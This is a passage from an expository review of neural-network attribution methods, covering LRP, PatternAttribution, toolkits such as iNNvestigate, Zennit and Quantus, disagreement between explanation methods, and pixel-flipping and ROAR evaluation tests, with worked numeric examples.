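Such gaps arise because LRP and similar methods need a rule for every type of layer, whereas deep-learning software already provides what the gradient needs. For example, Sixt and colleagues had to extend the code they took from iNNvestigate to test modified backpropagation methods on ResNet-50, because it did not support the network's residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. They also noted in 2020 that the library could not handle recurrent networks, which process sequences step by step. A researcher who wants to include every method in a comparison therefore has a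 reason to choose an older, simpler network such as VGG-16, and the results may not carry over to newer networks.

Alber made a similar grid for one photograph of a baseball. The quality of a method's maps varied considerably between networks, and some methods gave very sparse maps on the deeper ones. The differences between methods also seemed to grow as the networks became more complex. One photograph is weak evidence for a trend, but the variation is a reason not to choose a method for a new network based on its maps on VGG-16.

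### What the current version still supports

The current version of iNNvestigate does not include PatternNet or PatternAttribution. According to the changelog, version 2.0.0, which moved the library to TensorFlow 2, "temporarily" removed both. The next release deleted the leftover code for fitting them, which reduced the original interface from three steps to two. DeepLIFT, which the developers had added in a trial version, is also gone. The library still offers the gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient times input, integrated gradients, DeConvNet, Guided Backpropagation, deep Taylor decomposition and several forms of LRP.

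PatternNet and PatternAttribution were still missing from iNNvestigate 2.1.2. *Recent Releases of innvestigate*, a page on the open-source software tracker Ecosyste.ms, listed that version as the newest in March 2026, when it was more than two years old. The project has not shut down, and Ecosyste.ms recorded a change to its code in April 2025. To use the reference implementation of PatternAttribution, a researcher has to install the 1.x line, which its developers tested with Python 3.6 and TensorFlow 1.12. The alternative is to reimplement the method. The backward pass takes only a few lines, but fitting the patterns takes more work, and researchers would again have to determine whether a surprising map came from the method or the code.

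### DeepExplain, Captum and Zennit

Anders, Neumann and colleagues (2021) compare five toolkits, including their own, Zennit, in *Software for Dataset-wide XAI*. Like iNNvestigate, these toolkits let the user change the method while keeping the network and image fixed. The table combines the paper's comparison with the current state of iNNvestigate and leaves out TorchRay, which has no LRP.

| Toolkit | Software it works with | LRP | Other methods |
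|---|---|---|---|
| iNNvestigate 2.1 | TensorFlow | several rules, with presets | gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, DeConvNet, Guided Backpropagation |
| DeepExplain | TensorFlow | epsilon rule only | DeepLIFT, integrated gradients, occlusion, Shapley values |
| Captum | PyTorch | epsilon rule only | DeepLIFT, Guided Backpropagation, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM, occlusion, LIME, SHAP |
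| Zennit | PyTorch | all common rules, with presets | Guided Backpropagation, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, occlusion |

None of the four toolkits includes PatternAttribution. DeepExplain accompanied the study by Ancona and colleagues, and Anders and colleagues describe it as unmaintained. Captum has the widest choice of methods, but its limited support for LRP was one of the reasons Anders and colleagues wrote Zennit. Their comparison concentrates on LRP rules, where Zennit is strongest, and covers Captum as it was at the time.

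Zennit lets users assign a rule to each layer by its type or position. Its standard preset uses the epsilon rule for fully connected layers, the gamma rule (which favours positive contributions) for convolutional layers, and a rule for bounded inputs in the first layer. It can also combine LRP with SmoothGrad and temporarily rewrite parts of a network so that the rules apply.

Most toolkits are tied to one framework, so a study of a PyTorch network may not be able to use the reference code for a TensorFlow method. *A meta-tool for cross-framework access to PyTorch and Tensorflow visualisation methods* describes a program that addresses this problem by running most Captum methods on TensorFlow models, though the conversion can introduce errors.

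### Quantus and its groups of measures

*Quantus* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2022) presents a toolkit that takes a network, a set of images and finished attribution maps, and applies many evaluation measures to the maps. Hedström and colleagues sorted these measures into six groups. The maps can come from any source, so Quantus could score PatternAttribution if someone supplied the maps. Quantus can also compute maps itself with methods from Captum, Zennit and tf-explain, a TensorFlow package.

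| Group | What the measures check | Example | In the paper | On a later list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | whether features with higher scores affect the output more | deleting pixels in order of their scores | 9 | 12 |
| Robustness | whether the map stays stable when the image changes slightly | the largest change in the map over many small changes to the image | 4 | 8 |
| Localization | whether the scores fall within a marked region | whether the top-scoring pixel lies on the object | 6 | 7 |
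| Complexity | whether the map relies on few features | how unevenly the scores are spread | 3 | 3 |
| Randomization | whether the map changes with random weights or another class | comparing the map with one for a randomly chosen class | 2 | 4 |
| Axiomatic | whether the map has certain formal properties | whether the scores add up to the change in output from the reference input | 3 | 3 |

The later list comes from Ecosyste.ms' *quantus* page, which reproduces the project's documentation. By comparison, Hedström and colleagues counted two measures in Captum and none in iNNvestigate, although iNNvestigate has perturbation analysis.

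Only the first group is called "faithfulness", and an unfaithful map can still score well in some of the others. A method that returned the same map for every image would be perfectly robust. A map that highlighted one random pixel would be as simple as possible. Localization measures assume that the network relies on the object, so they would penalise a map that highlights the leaf behind the cabbage butterfly even if the network relies on the leaf. Averaging all six groups into one grade would therefore mix faithfulness with other qualities.

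*Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a review of explanations for models that combine several kinds of input, sorts the measures it found into Quantus's six groups. *Evaluate with the Inverse* (2025) added its own measure of explanation quality to the toolkit. Ecosyste.ms recorded changes to Quantus in July 2025. Anders and colleagues mention OpenXAI alongside Quantus as another evaluation toolkit. XAI-Units supplies cases with known right answers.

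The documentation warns that the inventors of the measures have not checked these implementations, and that a measure may not capture what they claimed. Hedström and colleagues add that results can depend heavily on a measure's settings, such as the colour that replaces deleted pixels. The package MetaQuantus, from *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023), addresses the reliability of the measures.

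### Choices that change a map without changing the method

Two people can run the same method on the same network and image and still get different maps. The first choice they face is whether to explain the logit or the probability. If S_k is the logit of class k and p_k its probability, then for any pixel xᵢ

∂p_c/∂xᵢ = p_c · (∂S_c/∂xᵢ − Σ_k p_k · ∂S_k/∂xᵢ)

Suppose a network assigns a probability of 0.9 to "junco" and 0.1 to "sparrow". One pixel has a gradient of 2 for both logits, and another has a gradient of 1 for "junco" and −1 for "sparrow". A gradient map of the "junco" logit ranks the first pixel higher, 2 to 1. A map of the "junco" probability gives the first pixel 0, because it affects both logits equally, and the second 0.18. Both maps are correct, but they measure different things, and toolkits have not always computed the same one. The release notes in Safety CLI's *tf explain*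 list a switch from probabilities to raw scores as a fix, so gradient maps made before and after that release are not comparable. The example code on iNNvestigate's page removes the softmax before computing a map.

Toolkits also differ in their presets for LRP. In Zennit, "LRP" can mean a mixture of three rules, while Anders and colleagues describe Captum as using the epsilon rule in every layer at the time. With a small ε, Captum's version is close to gradient times input on a network such as VGG-16, so it would not be surprising if those two maps agreed.

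The **reference input** affects integrated gradients because each score depends on how far the pixel's value is from the reference. If a linear model gives a weight of 2 to a white pixel, whose value is 1, the pixel's score is 2 against a black reference, 1 against mid-grey and 0 against white. Alber tried all three references on a photograph with VGG-16, and the maps varied considerably, although none of the references contains any information about the image.

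The same choice is easy to overlook in other methods. In Alber's code, integrated gradients starts from black, but LIME and occlusion set the covered areas to zero after preprocessing. The standard preprocessing for VGG-16 subtracts the average colour of the training images, so zero corresponds to a greyish average. Comparing the resulting maps therefore mixes the effect of the method with the effect of the baseline colour. Gradient times input likewise assigns zero to average-coloured pixels in such a network, rather than to black ones.

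**Batch normalization** is a layer that rescales and shifts the outputs of another layer by amounts learned in training. Once training is over, those amounts are constants, and one can either leave the layer separate or merge it into the linear layer before it. The network's output is identical either way, but LRP's scores need not be. Take a neuron with contributions of 6 and −2, followed by a batch-normalization layer that subtracts 2. The result is 2, which is also its relevance in this example. With the epsilon rule and ε = 1, the scores are:

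| Treatment of batch normalization | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| merged into the linear layer | 4 | −1.33 |
| kept as a separate layer | 3.2 | −1.07 |
| skipped on the way back | 2.4 | −0.8 |

The ratio between the two inputs stays the same, but the neuron counts for more or less relative to others in the same layer, which can change the final map. All three treatments are in use. Zennit can merge the layers automatically, and CRAN's notes on innsight, an R toolkit, list a rule that skips batch normalization. iNNvestigate could not combine batch normalization with LRP until version 1.0.9. Alber called the effect of such decompositions an open question. Anders and colleagues cite later work that found merging could noticeably improve maps.

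To turn the scores into a picture, iNNvestigate's example code adds up the red, green and blue scores at each position and divides the sums by the largest absolute sum. A pixel that scores 3 for red, 0 for green and −3 for blue therefore vanishes, whereas a toolkit that combined the channels by their overall size would show it as important. Dividing by the maximum also hides the scale, so a map for a logit of 12 may look as strong as a map for a logit of 0.3. It can also hide most of an object. If one pixel has a score of 10 and the rest of a bird scores 1, the bird almost disappears.

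Many gradient maps also lose the sign, because they show absolute or squared values. Alber found that the choice between the two changed SmoothGrad maps significantly. Squaring turns a ratio of 3 to 1 into 9 to 1, which makes the map look cleaner and more focused but adds no information. The sign can also affect test results. When Sixt and colleagues replaced a network's last layer with random weights, some LRP and deep Taylor maps looked the same except that every sign was reversed. They therefore compared each original map with both the new map and its sign-reversed version, and kept the higher similarity. Otherwise, the methods would have appeared much more sensitive to the last layer than they were.

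### An error in the code for a well-known test

When Sixt and colleagues ran Guided Backpropagation through a test like the junco experiment of Adebayo and colleagues, their maps did not match the published ones. They report in a footnote that they confirmed a bug in the earlier study's implementation. The bug kept the maps of Guided Backpropagation, and of its combination with Grad-CAM, identical for the early layers.

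The main criticism still holds. Using their own code, Sixt and colleagues still found that the Guided Backpropagation map did not change when they randomized the last layer of VGG-16, which determines the predicted class. But the published junco maps made the method look less dependent on the early layers than it is.

Nobody could have found this error by looking at the maps. The test was meant to reveal maps that stayed unchanged, so the bug looked like a striking result about the method. The error was discovered because a second group ran the test with different code. Shared libraries make such errors less likely, since more people use and check the same code, but they also reduce the number of independent implementations that could expose a mistake. Version 2.0.0 of iNNvestigate added automatic tests to ensure that its maps match those of version 1.0.9. These tests catch accidental changes,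 but they would not catch an error that version 1.0.9 already contained.

### What one can learn by looking

A grid of maps can show that methods disagree on an image if the settings match. It can also reveal crude failures, such as a map that is the same for "cat" and "dog", but it is much less useful for choosing between reasonable-looking maps. Hedström and colleagues give an example with four gradient-based methods on an ImageNet photograph, where looking at the maps is not enough to tell which is preferable. They call people questionable judges of an explanation's quality.

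Alber discusses a handwritten 3 that a network with over 99 percent accuracy classified as a 2. Maps from several methods suggested that the top stroke counted in favour of a 2 and that a stroke on the left counted against a 3. Alber suggests that the network may have been trained on too few 3s with such a stroke, but calls this a presumption that depends on the maps being meaningful. The agreement between methods is only limited evidence, since many of them send the same score back through the same weights and could share an error. For a photograph that VGG-16 misclassified as a pinwheel, the maps differed so much that Alber considered any interpretation speculation.

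Maps are more useful when they lead to a hypothesis that someone can check without them. Alber computed LRP maps for the whole ImageNet validation set and measured how much of each map fell inside the box marking the object. The "basketball" class had the lowest share, which suggested that the network recognised a sports scene instead of a ball. When one photograph showed a basketball without such a scene, the network called it a ping-pong ball. That mistake supports the hypothesis whether or not LRP is faithful, though the network could have misclassified a single photograph for other reasons.

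Anders and colleagues give a similar example to demonstrate two companion programs to Zennit that sort and display large collections of maps. In a set of horse photographs, the images in one cluster shared a copyright notice at the bottom. The maps highlighted the notice and gave parts of the horse negative scores. The notice is plainly visible in the photographs, but the maps are the only evidence that the classifier relies on it. Testing that claim would require removing the notice and running the classifier again.

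## How much the methods disagree, and what practitioners do about it

A grid of heatmaps can show that two methods disagree about a photograph, but not by how much, or whether the difference would matter to someone using the maps. Krishna, Han and colleagues set out to measure disagreement in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022; final version 2024), which gave the problem its name. They asked practitioners what they count as a disagreement, turned the answers into formulas, and applied the formulas to six methods.

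### What data scientists count as a disagreement

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. All of them used methods such as LIME, SHAP or gradients at work, and 22 said they almost always ran several methods on the same prediction. Twenty-one had often seen the results conflict.

Differences in scores hardly bothered the practitioners. Twenty-four of the 25 said that scores from different methods are not comparable, since LIME returns the coefficients of a linear model and SHAP returns Shapley values. Instead, they typically looked at the five to ten top-ranked features, and 21 called this set the most critical information. Nineteen also checked whether each feature counted for or against the prediction, and 18 checked the order of the top features. Sixteen compared particular pairs, such as whether salary mattered more than credit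 score in a loan decision.

One participant described a rejected loan application where one explanation showed a bankruptcy counting toward the rejection and another showed the bankruptcy counting against the rejection. The participant would have trusted the model's prediction given the first explanation but not the second.

### Six measures of agreement

Krishna and colleagues derived six measures from these answers. Four use only the top k features, ranked by absolute score. The other two compare the rankings of any chosen set of n features.

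Suppose a model has four features and two methods return these scores:

Method A: 0.9, −0.6, 0.4, 0.1

Method B: 0.5, 0.8, 0.2, −0.3

The top three features are (1, 2, 3) for method A and (2, 1, 4) for method B.

| Measure | Formula | Result for k = 3, n = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | features in both top-k lists, divided by k | 2/3 |
| Rank agreement | features in both lists at the same position, divided by k | 0 |
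| Sign agreement | features in both lists with the same sign, divided by k | 1/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | features in both lists with the same position and sign, divided by k | 0 |
| Rank correlation | 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a feature's two ranks | 0.6 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | pairs of features in the same order, divided by n(n − 1)/2 | 2/3 |

Both methods put features 1 and 2 in the top three, but in opposite order, so rank agreement is 0. Only feature 1 has the same sign in both.

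These numbers mean little unless they are compared with what chance would produce. Two random orderings agree on half of all pairs on average, so a pairwise rank agreement of 0.5 is no better than chance. With seven features and k = 5, any two top-five lists must share at least three features, and random lists have an average feature agreement of 0.71. Rank agreement can make similar lists look unrelated. If method B returned method A's list with one new feature inserted at the top, every other feature would move down one place, and rank agreement would be 0.

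### Agreement on tables, text and photographs

The six methods were LIME, KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP that works by sampling), the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. Krishna and colleagues ran them on two tables of personal data. COMPAS has seven features and a rating of the risk of reoffending for each of 4,937 criminal defendants, and German Credit has twenty features for each of 1,000 loan applicants. For each table they trained a logistic regression, a neural network and two kinds of tree-based model. They also used a recurrent network that sorts news sentences by topic and ResNet-18, an ImageNet classifier.

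Among the gradient-based methods on COMPAS, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. For the neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on multiple defendants. Disagreement was stronger on German Credit, and it was about as strong for the neural networks as for logistic regression, or stronger. Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models are harder to explain, so different methods go wrong in different ways.

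That may be part of the reason, but it cannot explain the two camps, because they also appear with logistic regression, whose weights anyone can read. The gradient and SmoothGrad rank the model's features by weight, while gradient times input and integrated gradients (with a reference input of zero) rank them by weight times the feature's value. Both rankings are correct, as with the two investments. The study did not include LRP or PatternAttribution, but on a ReLU network LRP's z rule gives the same scores as gradient times input, so LRP with that rule would belong to the second camp.

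Agreement was lower on the news sentences. Krishna and colleagues compared each method's top 11 words, a quarter of an average sentence, and found rank agreement below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Even the gradient and gradient-times-input methods had a feature agreement of only 0.61.

For photographs, agreement between methods depended on what counted as a feature. LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole regions, taken from hand-drawn outlines of the objects, and agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90 and a feature agreement of 0.95. The gradient-based methods scored single pixels, and the rank correlation between two of them, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, was 0.001. Other pairs agreed about as little.

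LIME and KernelSHAP have an advantage here because both switch regions on and off and fit a linear model to the outputs. The pixel result is also hard to interpret, because the definition of rank correlation leaves open whether to rank scores with or without their signs. If signs are included, two maps could both concentrate on a bird and still be uncorrelated, since the scores of neighbouring pixels often differ in sign.

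### Newer networks

Image classifiers today are often vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and treat each patch as a token. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) ran 13 attribution methods on eight networks, both convolutional and transformer-based. A method's rank on convolutional networks did not reliably carry over to transformers. They measured the quality of each method's maps, for example whether the highest attribution score fell on the object, so their results cannot be compared with the agreement figures of Krishna and colleagues.

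On many transformers, the methods cannot be compared because they do not run. Nishankar and colleagues could apply AttnLRP, the LRP variant for attention layers, to only one of their transformers. *HiLRP* (2026), which proposes its own LRP variant, reports that classic LRP ran on none of the modern networks it tested. It also extended an attention-aware variant to five networks that merge patches as they go deeper, without adding rules for the merging. Relevance shrank to exactly zero in the deep layers of four networks and more than tripled in the fifth.

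The LRP variants that do run can differ a great deal. *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (2025) ranked methods on transformers and placed a combination of LRP and attention weights in the top three, but classic LRP in the latter part of the ranking. How far LRP agrees with another method on a transformer therefore depends on the variant used.

### How people choose between conflicting explanations

Krishna and colleagues also ran an online survey of 25 people, about half from universities and half from industry. Each saw five pairs of explanations for the COMPAS neural network, drawn as bar charts of the seven features. In 68 percent of the answers, participants said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. That figure probably understates the problem, because for each pair of methods the researchers had picked the defendant on whom the two rankings agreed most.

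Participants who saw any disagreement then had to say which explanation they would rely on. In 38 percent of cases they answered "it depends". They chose KernelSHAP in 67 percent of the disagreements that included it, and gradient times input in 7 percent of those that included it.

A third of the reasons concerned the method's theory or the date of its paper, with newer methods assumed to be better, and not the explanations on the screen. Another 23 percent were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. In 32 percent, the participant preferred the explanation that better matched their intuition. Choosing this way favors plausible explanations and can hide the faults an explanation should reveal. One participant noticed that gradient times input gave weight only to age and race, and thought this could indicate biased data. If the network did rely on race, someone who discarded that explanation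 because it looked wrong would miss the problem.

Fourteen participants said they met such conflicts in their own work. Seven had personal rules for choosing a method, such as preferring good documentation or, in one person's words, "picking their favorite algorithm". Five had no way to decide, and only two said they would measure how faithful the explanations were. The paper's widely quoted figure of 86 percent, for practitioners who rely on arbitrary rules or do not know what to do, therefore represents 12 of these 14 people. The group is too small for a precise estimate, though the figure fits what the other participants said about their choices.

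### How the reference input creates conflict

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, reproduced the disagreement on COMPAS but dispute what it means. They argue that the methods disagree mainly because they measure effects differently, above all in the reference input they use, and much less because they differ in quality.

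Their first example is a network trained on data from a known formula:

Y = X₁ + X₂ + X₃² + X₄ + noise

X₁ averages 0 and X₂ averages 2. If the network has learned the formula perfectly, the contributions for an input with X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 2.5 are 1 and 2.5 when measured from zero, so X₂ ranks first. They are 1 and 0.5 when measured from the averages, so X₁ ranks first. Bar charts of the two results would seem to contradict each other, although each is correct for its reference input. Koenen and Wright warn that someone could choose the reference input to make a particular feature look important.

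The two methods' scores for X₂ can conflict on a single input, but they are perfectly correlated across many inputs because one is always x₂ and the other is always x₂ − 2. Such a shift can change the ranking of features within one prediction, which Krishna and colleagues compared, but it doesn't affect how one feature's scores correlate across many predictions, which Koenen and Wright mostly examined.

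They tested the idea with simulated data in which twelve features had known, separate effects on the outcome. For each setting they trained 200 networks and correlated each method's scores with the true effects on 1,000 test inputs. When they rescaled every feature to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, most methods came close to the true effects and so to one another. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and methods based on Shapley values did well throughout. Gradient times input and LRP's z and epsilon rules did well when effects were linear and worse when they were not. LRP's alpha-beta rule was sometimes no better than guessing. Correlations for the gradient and SmoothGrad varied widely around zero.

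A second simulation nearly reversed the order. Koenen and Wright used twenty features, ten of which had no effect, and counted how many of the ten useful features each method placed in its top ten. The gradient was almost perfect for linear effects and for categories, while integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with a single reference input had clear weaknesses. Those two methods rank an important feature low when its value is near that of the reference input, because it then contributes almost nothing to that prediction, whereas the gradient still measures how the network responds to the feature.

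Koenen and Wright present the agreement in their first simulation as evidence against the disagreement problem. The agreement explains much of the problem, but someone who has to justify one loan decision sees one ranking, and the shift changes that ranking. Their data also leave out the hardest case, where features share a disturbance, as the two features do in the example of Kindermans and colleagues. The features in their simulation are independent, and their effects simply add up. Koenen and Wright also define the ideal score for a linear model as weight times value. By that definition, (3, −2) is the right answer for the input (3, 2), and PatternAttribution's (1, 0) is an error.

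When features are correlated, methods can disagree even if they use the same reference input. *GRANITE* (2026) gives a toy example in which one feature enters the model only as 2x₄. Filling in missing features independently of the known ones recovers this term, but filling them in with values consistent with the known ones adds a nonlinear term, because x₄ is correlated with another feature.

### Training a network until its explanations agree

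Another response is to change how the network is trained. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) added a penalty to the training objective that grows as the correlation between the gradient and integrated gradients falls, in both scores and rankings. A setting between 0 and 1 controls the weight of this penalty relative to accuracy. They trained small networks on three tables of data, covering bank marketing, Californian housing and electricity.

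On the housing data, with the setting at 0.5, pairwise rank agreement between the gradient and integrated gradients rose from 87 to 96 percent on inputs the network had not seen. Agreement also rose between SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not used in training, from 56 percent, little better than chance, to 79 percent. On the electricity data, the penalty reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points, and the networks remained more accurate than linear models on all three tables.

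To check whether the methods had come to agree on meaningless scores, Schwarzschild and colleagues added random features to the data and measured the share of inputs for which one appeared in a method's top five. That share fell from 11.8 to 9.1 percent for LIME on the electricity data, and from 43.1 percent to less than 1 percent for SmoothGrad on the bank data. The explanations had therefore not turned into noise, but a method can keep random features out of the top five and still rank the real ones in the wrong order.

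The training also produces a different network. If two maps conflict on the original network but agree on the new one, their agreement doesn't show which map was right about the original. Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that agreement does not in itself make a model more interpretable, but they value it because it makes the choice of method matter less in practice.

Even without special training, methods can agree because they share a flaw. In the saturation example of Sundararajan and colleagues, the gradient, gradient times input and LRP's z rule all give the only feature a score of 0. A majority vote would therefore overrule integrated gradients, the only one of the four methods that gives the feature a nonzero score.

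### LRP and PatternAttribution under a protocol for disagreements

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, object to treating every conflict between methods as a finding. They describe an attribution method as a set of choices, including the value function, which defines the model's output when some features are missing; the reference input; the path from the reference to the actual input; and the perturbation distribution, which defines the altered inputs the method tries. In their view, a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share these four choices. For example, the gradient and KernelSHAP compute different quantities, so we should expect them to disagree.

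They propose four steps for investigating a disagreement. First, the researcher checks that both methods explain the same output and use the same features. Second, the researcher compares their value functions and reference inputs. Third, the researcher estimates each method's approximation error by running it with more computation. Fourth, the researcher should report a substantive disagreement only if everything matches.

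Sarpong and Commey do not classify PatternAttribution, but its derivation supplies what the protocol asks for. The comparison here is with LRP's z rule.

| Step | LRP, z rule | PatternAttribution | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output and features | one logit, pixels | one logit, pixels | yes, with the same class and preprocessing |
| Reference input | zero at every neuron | the estimated distractor at every neuron | no |
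| Approximation error | only rounding | error from estimating the patterns | can be checked by fitting the patterns on other images |

Neither method deletes features or tests altered inputs, so the root point at each neuron is the closest they come to defining absence. For the input (3, 2) in the two-feature model, the z rule uses (0, 0) as the root point and PatternAttribution uses (2, 2). Because these differ, the methods fail the second step. Under the protocol, the conflict between their attributions, (3, −2) and (1, 0), therefore reflects the methods' choices and is not evidence about the model.

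The protocol helps stop people from reading such a conflict as a sign that the model is unstable or that one of the programs has a bug, but it goes too far as a rule about what is informative. If the z rule were measured from (2, 2) instead of zero, its scores would be the weights times the remaining (1, 0). These are the same as PatternAttribution's scores, so once the reference inputs match, there are no longer two different methods to compare.

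Subtracting (1, 0) from (3, −2) leaves (2, −2), the distractor's two contributions, which cancel each other in the model. Neither map shows this cancellation on its own, but a user who knows both reference inputs can find it from the difference. In a network as deep as VGG-16, the subtraction isolates the distractor's contributions less cleanly, because each layer divides up relevance that the two methods have already distributed differently in the layers above.

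## Tests that remove features and measure the output

Removing the copyright notice from the horse photographs would test whether the network relies on it, as the attribution map suggests. Feature-removal tests extend this idea to the whole map. If the map ranks the regions of an image correctly, destroying the top-ranked ones should lower the class score faster than destroying regions at random. The test requires no human judge and no correct map for comparison, and LRP and PatternAttribution both did well in early versions of it. But the result also depends on how one destroys a region, and much of the later work addresses that problem.

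### How pixel flipping works

Bach and colleagues tested early LRP maps on images with only two pixel values by flipping one pixel at a time and recording the classifier's output. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the test to colour photographs. The name "pixel flipping" stuck, although their version replaces whole regions:

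1. Divide the image into regions nine pixels square and rank them by their attribution scores.
2. Replace the top-ranked region with random colours, run the network on the damaged image and record the class score.
3. Replace the next region as well, and continue until 100 regions, or about 16 percent of the image, are gone.
4. Average the drop in the score over all steps and all images.

The result is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. Let f(x₀) be the score for the intact image, f(xₖ) the score after k replacements, and L the total number of replacements. For one image,

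AOPC = (1 / (L + 1)) · Σₖ [f(x₀) − f(xₖ)], with k running from 0 to L

Suppose the score starts at 0.9 and two maps rank the same three regions in different orders. With the first map, the score falls to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which gives an AOPC of 0.425. With the second, it falls to 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, which gives 0.25. Both end with the same damaged image, but the first map has the higher AOPC because it ranks the important regions first.

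Samek and colleagues call this order "most relevant first". The test can also start at the bottom of the ranking, which is called "least relevant first". If the map is good, the score should then stay high for as long as possible.

Pixel flipping uses only the order of the scores. A map that scores three regions 3, 2 and 1 gets the same result as one that scores them 300, 2 and −50, so the test cannot show whether the sizes of the scores are right.

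### LRP against the gradient and DeConvNet

Samek and colleagues compared LRP, DeConvNet and the gradient on 5,040 images each from ImageNet and two collections of scenes, MIT Places and SUN397. They repeated each run ten times with new random colours. LRP had the largest AOPC on all three collections, with the epsilon rule slightly ahead of the alpha-beta rule. DeConvNet came second and the gradient last. On SUN397, the gradient did worse than a random ordering.

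Samek and colleagues, several of whom had developed LRP, argued that the test does not favour it, because replacing regions has nothing to do with the conservation of relevance. They also used LRP's existing settings without tuning them. However, they acknowledged that the gradient addresses a slightly different problem, since it measures the effect of tiny changes and the test makes large ones. They reduced the three colour values of each pixel's gradient to one overall size, which discards the sign, while LRP's scores kept their sign. Only the LRP ranking could therefore put evidence against the class last.

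They had no classifier trained on SUN397, so they used the one trained on MIT Places. They suggest that the gradient did badly on SUN397 because it describes the network's behaviour close to the image, where training had not shaped that behaviour properly. The same problem could affect the test on any dataset, because every image with 100 squares of random colour is also unlike anything in the training data.

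### PatternAttribution on VGG-16

Kindermans and colleagues ran a similar test on VGG-16. They divided each photograph into 9×9-pixel patches and added up the attribution scores in each patch. They then replaced up to 100 patches, starting with the highest total, and filled each with its own mean colour instead of random colours. After each replacement, they recorded the softmax probability of the class that the network had originally predicted.

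A random order lowered the probability most slowly. The one-pattern estimator lowered it only somewhat faster. The filter-based estimator was faster still, and LRP's z rule slightly faster than that. PatternAttribution with the two-component estimator lowered it fastest, by a wide margin. This is the strongest evidence for the method from a whole network, since the ρ measure applies to only one neuron at a time.

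The one-pattern estimator's poor result is surprising because it had done well on ρ in the convolutional layers and had clearly beaten the filter. The same estimators therefore rank differently on two tests in the same paper. Estimating the signal well in most layers was not enough to produce a good map. One possible reason is that the one-pattern estimator was weaker in the fully connected layers, where the backward pass starts, so errors there affect every layer below.

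The choice of replacement can also determine in advance which method does best. In the two-feature model with weights (1, −1), the input (−1, −2) gives an output of 1, and the distractor is (−2, −2). The table shows how much the output drops when each feature alone is replaced.

| Replacement value | Drop for the first feature | Drop for the second feature | Method with the same scores |
|---|---|---|---|
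| zero | −1 | 2 | z rule |
| the distractor's value | 1 | 0 | PatternAttribution |

In any linear model, the drop in output when a feature is removed equals its z-rule score if the feature is replaced with zero, and its PatternAttribution score if it is replaced with the distractor. The replacement therefore acts as the test's reference input, and a method that uses the same reference has an advantage.

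Replacing a patch with its mean colour falls somewhere between these cases, because it removes edges and texture but keeps the local brightness. If brightness is a distractor for VGG-16, this replacement is more like PatternAttribution's reference input than like zero. Kindermans and colleagues report results for only one kind of replacement, so it is unclear how much of PatternAttribution's lead would remain with another.

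### When the damage itself lowers the score

A network trained on intact photographs may react to the damage as well as to the missing information. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* by replacing a random 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of ResNet-50 fell from 76.68 percent to 0.5 percent, but new networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53 percent. The damaged photographs still contained most of the information needed to classify them, but the original network could not use it.

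This makes a steep curve hard to interpret. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022), which used random noise as a comparison on VGG-16, attributes the drop partly to the lost information and partly to the unnatural pattern of isolated pixels. A map could therefore get a high AOPC if its top scores were scattered so that the damage disrupted the network as much as possible.

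*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review by Samek and other developers of LRP, reports a pixel-flipping test on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 in which removed pixels were filled in from their surroundings to avoid visible artefacts. Integrated gradients caused by far the fastest drop in the network's output at first, but the curve then levelled off. The review attributes the early drop to adversarial effects, in which small changes to an image alter the output without removing the evidence for a class. It reports no such effects with LRP or occlusion. If this is right, integrated gradients scored best early on because it found pixels where small changes easily cause errors, rather than the features the network normally uses. One could also argue that a pixel is relevant by definition if removing it changes the output. The two views differ on whether an explanation should cover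 the network's behaviour on unusual inputs or only on ordinary ones.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They computed an attribution map for every training and test image, replaced the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour, and trained a new network from scratch on the modified images. If the new network is still accurate, the removed pixels held little information that was missing from the remaining pixels. A good map should therefore lead to low accuracy. They removed between 10 and 90 percent of the pixels and trained five networks for each method and removal level.

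These are the accuracies on ImageNet after removing 90 percent of the pixels:

| Ranking of pixels | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| Random | 63.53% |
| Edge detector | 65.94% |
| Gradient | 66.75% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 70.38% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared with the gradient | 11.09% |
| VarGrad with the gradient | 10.41% |

The three basic methods did worse than a random choice of pixels and worse than an edge detector that doesn't use the network. Ordinary SmoothGrad did not beat the random choice either. SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages the squares of SmoothGrad's noisy maps, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did far better.

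Squaring the scores of a single map, without averaging, raised the basic methods slightly above the random ranking. Squaring changes the order only by moving strongly negative scores to the top, so a removal test can give different results for the same map depending on whether it ranks features by signed score or absolute value.

Three of PatternAttribution's developers, including Kindermans, also worked on ROAR. The argument they made there against testing without retraining applies to their own experiment on VGG-16. But Hooker and colleagues did not test PatternAttribution or LRP, and they warned that their results for Guided Backpropagation and integrated gradients do not represent other methods of the same type.

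### What retraining hides

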